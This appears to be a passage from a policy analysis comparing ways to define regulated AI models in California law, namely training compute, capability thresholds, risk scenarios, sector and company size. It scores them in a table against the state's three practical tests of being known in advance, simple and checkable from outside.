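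Legislators have tried to write capability into definitions before. *Legal Considerations* describes a May 2024 version of SB 1047, an earlier California bill. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. Legislators replaced the performance test with a minimum training cost of $100 million after objections that the bill would stifle innovation, but the governor still vetoed the bill. Maldonado reports that New York's law at first covered distilled models too, but amendments in March 2026 removed them.

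The table shows how the main AI proposals fare on the three practical tests that the California Department of Technology must use when reviewing the state's definition. For AI uses, "in advance" means before a company builds the system.

| Basis for classification | Known in advance? | Simple? | Checkable from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, as now | Yes, as an estimate | Yes | Mostly |
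| Lower compute threshold for biology models | Yes, as an estimate | Yes | Partly, since outsiders may not see the training data |
| A capability threshold for each hazard | No | No | Only with access to the model |
| Risk scenarios | Partly | No | Only with facts about each place of use |
| Influence of a recommender system | Partly | No | Partly |
| Sector | Yes | Usually | Yes |

Capability thresholds do worst, mainly because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. OpenAI had only preliminary evidence about Astra's rating two weeks before it confirmed the model as Critical. A developer can forecast a model's abilities, but outsiders would find the forecast hard to check. A test on the finished model is too late for security during training, but the delay matters less for duties that start at release, such as filters on a public chatbot. California's wording allows for this because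 its criterion is whether developers can know a model's classification before they begin to train or deploy it, with a preference for earlier answers.

The three practical tests favour measures that are easy to apply, and none of them measures how well a definition tracks harm. Company size would do well on all three. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful AI instead of particular models or uses, much as American law does with banks and insurers. A company's accounts are easy to check, but regulators can't tell from its size through what mechanism one of its models might do harm.

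Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise that could include the small biology model. A law could set several thresholds, one for general capability and others for particular hazards, and cover any model that passed one of them. Some thresholds could be based on compute, which developers can estimate before training, and later hazard tests could determine the safeguards. The law would need regular updates. American export controls once defined a supercomputer by its operations per second, and the government had to keep raising the figure as ordinary computers became faster, until the measure was obsolete.

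The department must recommend that California match any definition in federal law, as far as that suits the purposes of the state's law. If Congress adopted Maldonado's proposal, California could end up with a capability-based definition, even though capability does worse than compute on all three of the state's practical tests.
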